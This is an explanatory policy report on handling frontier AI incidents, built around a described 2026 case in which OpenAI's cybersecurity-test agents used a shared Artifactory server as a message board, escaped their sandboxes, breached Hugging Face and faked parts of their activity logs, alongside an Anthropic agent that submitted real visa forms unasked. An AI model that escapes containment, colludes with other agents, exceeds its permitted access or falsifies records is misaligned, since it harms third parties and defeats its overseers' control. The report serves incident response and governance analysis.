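# Responding to a frontier AI incident when only the developer understands the system

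## What makes a frontier AI incident hard for outsiders to handle

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training one takes so much computing power that only a few companies do it. Each of these developers normally keeps its model on machines it controls and sells access over the internet. Many of these models now work as agents, meaning that software connects the model to tools and the model takes a series of actions on a computer by itself, sometimes for days. Sooner or later an agent will cause damage, or a person will use a model to cause it, and a government or an injured party will have to respond. Nearly everything they would want to examine will belong to the developer.

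In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion by an "autonomous AI agent" and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Governments have less access to information about frontier models than regulators have in older industries. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that aviation authorities can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. They argued that officials cannot assess the risks of frontier models for themselves without comparable information. Two years later, LawAI, a legal research institute, still saw a major knowledge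 gap between companies and governments when it wrote about the Hugging Face breach.

Three government bodies work on that gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the British government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

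### Misbehaviour and misuse

Misbehaviour means that a model acts against its operator's limits. Misuse means that a person directs a model to do harm.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a small case of misbehaviour by a model Anthropic was testing. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, though nobody had told it to. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

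*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the limits an operator has set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. (The US federal government now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", a change that Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.) "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys commands that someone hid in a web page, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. They also define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

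Two NIST officials, Raunak and Cihon (2026), had classified incidents slightly differently in the spring. *AI Incident Management* first sets aside attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, and then divides the incidents that AI itself causes into misuse and malfunction. Malfunction is a wider category than misbehaviour because it includes a chatbot that invents facts or flatters a user into a delusion, without escaping any limit placed on it.

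Whether an incident is misuse or misbehaviour determines whom responders pursue. In a misuse case, the culprit probably has an account and a payment method, and the developer can ban them while the police look for them. If the system misbehaved without a culprit, the best source of evidence is the developer, which may also have to pay for the damage.

The victim of an attack by AI agents may be unable to tell whether criminals are steering them. Hugging Face's servers would presumably have recorded much the same traffic if criminals had been steering the agents. The transcript, which records an agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results, settles the question, but Hugging Face did not have it.

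### Released products and internal tests

Both of these cases happened during a developer's own testing, because developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. So at any given moment, the strongest models are probably ones that outsiders cannot use and may not know about.

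The safeguards may be off as well. A public product usually runs behind classifiers, separate programs that flag or block certain inputs, outputs or actions. OpenAI did not use them in the cybersecurity test that led to the July breach. It had a decent reason, since it is hard to measure what a model can do if a filter keeps blocking it. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

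Earlier thinking about incident response mostly concerned products. Tech Policy Press (2024) described a developer's options during an AI-assisted cyberattack: cut off the malicious users, restrict access to customers the developer has vetted, cap how often anyone can use the model, or disable its riskier abilities. These measures are sensible, but most of them restrict what customers can do, so they don't apply to an incident during an internal test, which involves no customers.

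### Five things a responder needs

A responder needs records, the model itself, the tools that run and search it, computing power, and people who know how the developer trained it. The July breach gives a fair idea of how this works in practice, because OpenAI afterwards let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three had to work with over six days at the company, and what they lacked.

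Outsiders may lack many of the records of an incident, meaning transcripts and the logs of the machines around the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers, and the businesses that deploy agents, may hold information that no one else can access, such as the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A business that rents a model and builds a service on it has part of the record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an example in which such a business can collect its prompts, its customers' history and the traces of the agent's tool use, but not the model. A victim with no connection to the developer has the logs of its own systems and little else.

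Outside investigators may also be unable to query the model itself. OpenAI was generous in giving Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, but they could not query the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. This matters because a transcript shows only one run. To find out whether a model would do the same thing again, or would have stopped if the instructions had been clearer, someone has to run the same version again.

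Investigators need tools to rerun an agent after an incident. An agent is a model plus the software that gives it access to a computer, and what it does depends on the setting: which programs it can reach, which networks are open, and what other agents have left there. The developer built that setting and owns the systems that store and search the logs. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they asked OpenAI for more data, which it supplied on several occasions.

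Investigating an incident can also require expensive computing power. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), far more than three people could read, so the investigators used AI agents to read them. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI provided free. For comparison, ABC News puts CAISI's entire allocation at $10 million a year.

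The last difficulty is that some of the relevant knowledge is held by the developer's staff. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and one mentioned that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training might explain much of why hundreds of agents joined a common attack. An outsider could see the collaboration throughout the transcripts without learning that training had encouraged it.

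The developer has all five. An outsider with enough money can buy computing power, and a court or a statute may be able to extract records. The people seem harder to replace. Few engineers outside the company will know what it rewarded during training, and those inside work for the party under investigation.

### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

A government could try to investigate an incident by obtaining a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. The weights would let it run the model, but that might not be enough to find out what went wrong.

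In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a failure to a faulty line of code that a programmer wrote. A frontier model has no such line. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, so that the model's next attempt scores slightly better than the last. Nobody at Anthropic wrote a rule telling the model to look for the real visa form if the practice form failed to load, and nobody could find one by opening the file of weights. Researchers can trace some of what happens among the weights, but their methods are far from fully explaining a complicated action. In practice, having the weights lets someone run experiments on the model.

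Experiments matter because the same action can have quite different causes, and the right fix depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them would be enough. But if the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs something much more robust and expensive.

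Even good experiments on the weights don't show where the behaviour came from. After the July breach, METR listed the questions that an independent investigation should answer. One of them, according to the technology news site The Decoder, was whether specific runs of reinforcement learning had strengthened the misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic process rewards the attempts that score well. To answer that question, an investigator would want several things that the final weights don't include: checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from earlier in training), the tasks, the scoring rules and probably a conversation with whoever designed them.

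### The tasks of a response, in order

The federal guidance groups its advice into five stages that suit a developer: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. An outsider's work divides more naturally into six tasks. These overlap a good deal, and a different shortage tends to hold up each one.

1. Learn of the incident. Records are the bottleneck. A victim can see that something got in, but it may take the developer's logs to connect the intrusion to a particular model. And if an agent damages only the developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to raise the alarm.

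2. Stop it. Here the bottleneck is tools, since whoever controls the machines can switch the agent off. An injured party can change its passwords and disconnect its servers, which protects that party and leaves the agent running. This task cannot wait for an explanation. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause can take weeks, and says that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. Containment covers whatever keeps an incident from continuing or spreading before anyone knows the cause.

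3. Secure the evidence. Records again, and now speed counts. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes that the developer spend the first six hours preserving material before interpreting it: save the logs, write down the exact version of the model, restrict who can touch either. Xiyue also sees the trouble with this. The company with the fastest access to the evidence has strong operational and reputational reasons to settle on a story early.

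4. Diagnose the cause. The model is the first bottleneck, and the people who trained it are the next. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts.

5. Repair the system. If the fix involves retraining, computing power becomes the limit, at a scale that hardly anyone but a developer has. Outsiders can at best check the repair, and for that they need access to the repaired model.

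6. Give a public account. The bottleneck is records once more, or really the right to publish from them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what Wijk and colleagues wrote. They say that, apart from the cuts they flag in the text, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run those models. This makes an incident much easier for outsiders to handle in some ways and much harder in others.

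Outsiders can examine a model much more easily when its weights are published, because they can repeat a test many times, or alter the weights and see what changes, without asking the developer for anything. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. Published weights still don't give investigators full access. The highest level of access in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* requires the training data and the training pipeline as well as the weights, and a download doesn't necessarily include either.

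Nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights, and the developer cannot shut down those copies or cut off access by closing accounts. Tech Policy Press judged in 2024 that a developer's usual containment tools are "minimal or non-existent" for such models. The worry was fairly abstract then, but in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to the next) that adapts its strategy as it goes. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more concerning than OpenAI's breach.

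Records of an incident may also be missing when the model is open. When a closed model causes harm, at least one company has logs, though it may be reluctant to share them. A copy of an open model runs on somebody's own machine, and that person decides whether to keep any logs. A law that requires developers to report incidents does not help much if they never find out about them. This is a good reason to adopt Matias and Zhang's proposal for incident reporting that is independent of developers.

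## How OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and who knew when

In the test that led to the July breach, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability. The agent proves that it got in by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects, and a program scores the attempt.

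Some of the tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues explain that it can be hard to tell whether a vulnerability gives an attacker a way in, and that ExploitGym's creators had unintentionally included some that don't. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, though some of those may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents assigned one of these tasks rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and it let the agents reason for a very long time because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Agents became more likely to look for a way around the test the longer they worked.

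The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use JFrog's Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many agents shared the same copy of Artifactory and the same login. They used it first to communicate with each other and then to get out of their sandboxes.

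### Seven weeks of warnings

The trouble began during training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open without the internet. It attacked Artifactory to get a connection and failed, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and soon they were using Artifactory as a message board.

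By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did in response. Also on 26 May, agents on an unrelated research job found publicly available access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, but its agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

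Nobody closed the message board, and OpenAI went on training models with access to it. On 11 June the company started training a new, "highly persistent" model that could benefit from the messages earlier models had left, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against* (Willison, 2026), a chronology drawn from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI confirms that the prototype behind most of the attack trained while both the board and the route to the internet were open. It later found that the model increasingly probed its surroundings during part of its training and was sometimes rewarded for doing so. OpenAI's inaction in May may therefore have given the next model a chance to practise.

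The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged an agent scanning the research network. The people who looked into it traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept it for another week.

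OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but the purpose of the run may be the reason. The run tested how well the agents could hack, so the responders expected to see some hacking. An alarm that would be obvious in an accounting department is much harder to interpret in that setting.

The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the system. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the early hours of 6 July they had a rebuilt version running, and that day they told JFrog about the flaw.

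The staff repaired the vulnerability in Artifactory quickly and competently, but they did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways out. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, or see why it mattered that the agents were communicating. Its on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached a public website.

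*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more worrying. Better detection would not have helped on 27 June, because the responders had already detected the behaviour and decided it was tolerable.

### The breach

On 8 July the agents set up a new message board, using a part of Artifactory that the repair hadn't covered. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among the 198 unsolved tasks, which made up 22% of the benchmark.

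The agents targeted Hugging Face because they guessed it might host material related to their tests. On 9 July they took over a poorly protected program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the other agents.

The break-in happened on Saturday 11 July. Early that morning an agent uploaded a dataset that exposed some of the credentials of Hugging Face's servers when they processed it. At 16:07 agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems. Within 13 hours they had gone from a single process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected servers). By the end they had run code on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded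 four private code repositories.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that whenever Hugging Face's staff closed one path, the agents rebuilt their access. On Monday 13 July, the security team cut the agents' network access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last logged action at 14:14 that day. That was about 46 hours after the first commands.

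Hugging Face seems to have thought it could improve on 46 hours. The agents had done most of their damage over a weekend, and it later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Still, Hugging Face had recognised an attack by an unknown party and ended it in two days. On the morning of that same Monday, agents at OpenAI had gained administrator control of Artifactory for a second time, and OpenAI didn't notice for six days.

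### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face went public on 16 July with its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes how the attacker got in, which kinds of systems it reached and its theft of credentials. By then the company had fixed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to the police. It had confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software it publishes, and had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still investigating whether the attacker had accessed customers' data.

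Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of a language model, which it uses to sort through the signals from its security systems. Most of these signals are noise, but a combination of them revealed the intrusion. The company could also tell that the attacker was an AI system, since the campaign consisted of many thousands of separate actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym.

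The two companies' timelines agree well on the main events, which is reassuring because they draw on different records. But Hugging Face's reconstruction is better than most victims could expect. Its own servers recorded only what happened on them. While fighting the intrusion, its staff also retrieved some of the agents' logs from the base on Modal's service and matched them against the company's own. Without those logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about what the agents did before reaching its servers.

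Hugging Face had 17,000 logged actions to analyze, too many to review quickly by hand, so it gave the job to AI models, starting with frontier models that it rented over the internet. Those models' safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained material from the attack, including real commands, malicious code and the messages that controlled the hacked machines. A classifier that screens such requests cannot distinguish a defender who wants to understand malicious code from a criminal who wants to improve it, because both send much the same text.

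Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says it did in hours what would usually take days. It also deciphered most of the code the agents had encrypted. Running the model locally also meant the company didn't have to send the logs, which were full of stolen credentials, to anyone else.

Perversely, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers for the attacking agents, while classifiers on rented models delayed Hugging Face, the victim. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers of those models, which may have included OpenAI. It says this isn't an argument against safeguards on rented models, but advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before an incident happens. This is good advice for a company that hosts AI models, but a hospital or a town council would find it harder to follow and would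 probably have to hire someone.

Despite all this effort, Hugging Face still could not say who had attacked it. In its 16 July disclosure, it wrote that it did not know which model the agents ran on, but suggested either a rented model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. It also noticed that the software around the model looked like a security research tool, which was close to the truth.

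Hugging Face also had a better clue than it realised. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, they found that the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. But attackers routinely work through machines they have hacked, as these agents did with the program on Modal, so even if Hugging Face had known whose server it was, it could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was another victim.

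The motive was also hard to see from outside. In a passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI describes the motive in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' chains of thought, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents had already figured out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they held back because they believed the program would check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. If that's right, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get past a check that didn't exist, and nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's logs.

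The public also didn't know who was behind the attack during the five days before OpenAI's announcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still describe the attacker only as an autonomous agent system. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, thought there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A government that wrongly guessed who was responsible during those five days could have done real harm.

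### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach as a customer, asking whether the attacker had obtained any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity around Artifactory. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders linked this to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, but at first they had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face. They traced the agents to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials.

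On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to warn it to cancel those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, which, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, filled in the part of the story that Hugging Face couldn't. OpenAI also began a wider shutdown and made a public announcement on 21 July.

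Making the connection took a lot of luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, which OpenAI says played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI would have had no new alarm to investigate, and Hugging Face would have had only an unfamiliar server name and a police report. Perhaps someone would have made the connection eventually, but the case could plausibly have stayed open.

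### Counting the days

The table counts from each event to 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the breach.

| Event | Date | Days until attribution |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access | around 26 May | about 55 |
| On-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue | 27 June | 23 |
| Responders find that Artifactory is compromised | 5 July | 15 |
| Agents run their first commands at Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 |
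| Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 13 July | 7 |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach | 16 July | 4 |

The 55-day figure measures how long somebody at OpenAI had known that its agents could get onto the internet when they weren't supposed to. It doesn't measure a delay in disclosing the breach, which took place in July; the agents that the team saw in May were on different work. For Hugging Face, the interval that matters is the nine days when it had been hacked and nobody could tell it by whom. For anyone who wants to prevent the next breach, the most useful interval is one that isn't in the table, the 14 days between the decision to let the run continue and the first commands at Hugging Face. Stopping the tests on 27 June, and keeping them stopped until someone understood the message board, would very probably have prevented the breach.

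OpenAI had the evidence throughout. The message board was on its own server and the transcripts were in its own storage, but nobody was reading them. In the transcripts, agents wrote in fairly plain language that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then joined in. OpenAI automatically monitored its models' chains of thought, but mainly for the agents that write code for its staff and much less for research runs. It says the monitoring it has since put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight both in tuning that system and in making this claim, but the claim is believable given how openly the agents discussed their plans.

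A developer may not know that its own models caused an incident, in which case outsiders can't find out by making it disclose what it knows. If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models were behind the breach, it would probably have received an honest no. A more specific question might have worked better. Hugging Face's investigators found the names of a server and a storage account, and OpenAI could have searched its own records for both. If Hugging Face had those names by 17 July and had sent them to the large developers that day, OpenAI might well have found the match without waiting for its agents to attack again.

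## Learning of an incident: what developers must report, to whom and how fast

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July 2026 that its models were probably behind the breach, and told the public a day later. No US law clearly required OpenAI to tell a government. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, reviewed the rules at the end of November and found no federal statute that clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape. They also found that no escape by then had clearly met the reporting threshold in the state laws.

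Three states have passed such laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". Article 73 applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

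| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, same definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
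| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident, same definition | 72 hours | A state agency | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authorities | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

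Because the three states share a definition, a developer that can withhold an event from California can probably withhold it from New York and Illinois too. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as an incident, if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A later amendment replaced that wording with California's.

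In Europe, the AI Omnibus amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but did not change the rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those rules.

### What a report contains and who can read it

A California report can be very short. Under the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to hand over transcripts or explain how the model got past its limits. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but it doesn't have to.

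The injured party may never see even this much. The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from the state. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security, but victims are not among the listed recipients. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must also write a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. So if OpenAI had reported the breach to California and told nobody else, Hugging Face could easily have learned nothing from the report.

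Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These summaries may be more useful than incident reports because they could alert the state to a dangerous model before anything happens, though a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise.

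The penalties for failing to report an incident are modest in the United States. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

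### Was the breach a critical safety incident?

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

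A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the July breach. The provisions on weights, catastrophe and loss of control all require actual harm, and the breach injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars. Although OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for several days, this did not count as a reportable loss of control under SB 53.

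That leaves the provision on deception, which has several conditions. The agents had certainly got round OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena pointed out that no public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide this. They may simply have used every means available to solve the task.

The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well agents could exploit a given piece of software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

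Arnold and Llerena thought that the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, since the breach was so far removed from mass injury or damage. But it may still have been met, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, and the same skills could do far more damage against other targets. The developer is the first to judge whether that amounts to a "materially increased" risk.

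Cal OES, California's emergency services agency, agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported. A spokesperson later added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

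Snow's answer looks premature given the order of events. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. Wijk and colleagues published their investigation on 26 August, 22 days after that deadline and 16 days after Snow had spoken. They found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which was important evidence of deception. It may not settle the question, because OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test and not the company's monitoring. But anyone applying the law would want to see such evidence before deciding.

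OpenAI already had the information in its own transcripts. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the reports that developers file, but its reporting section gives the agency no power to demand transcripts from a developer that files nothing. So the company that holds the facts decides whether they oblige it to report. Arnold and Llerena object that this reverses the purpose of reporting. Governments want reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but under these laws somebody has to establish both before a report is due.

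The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois won't do much about this. OpenAI's staff had tens of thousands of the agents' messages to go through and would have struggled to reach a considered view on deception within 72 hours. A cautious developer could report anyway, but a less cautious one could argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until its own investigation concludes that one occurred.

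SB 53 was a compromise that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

### The European duty

OpenAI did formally report the breach to the EU AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It seems to have acted quickly. In a story carried by Euronext, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public heard. (Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.)

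Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A theft of credentials and four private code repositories doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding.

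The Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act, is clearer. Most of the large developers, including OpenAI, have signed it. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so it had until 25 July, a deadline it met easily if the Commission's officials are right. The Code also requires much more detail than California does, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

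A further difficulty is that OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, points out that the Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and that Article 55 applies to models already on it. On this view, nobody had a clear duty to report. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, replies that OpenAI did have duties under the Act because another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe.

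Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the unreleased prototype had acted alone in attacking Hugging Face, the damage could have been just as bad, but the argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have applied. Since developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, a reporting duty that depends on release is likely to miss some of the most important incidents.

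OpenAI appears to read the duty narrowly. In May its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed both cases in September. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there.

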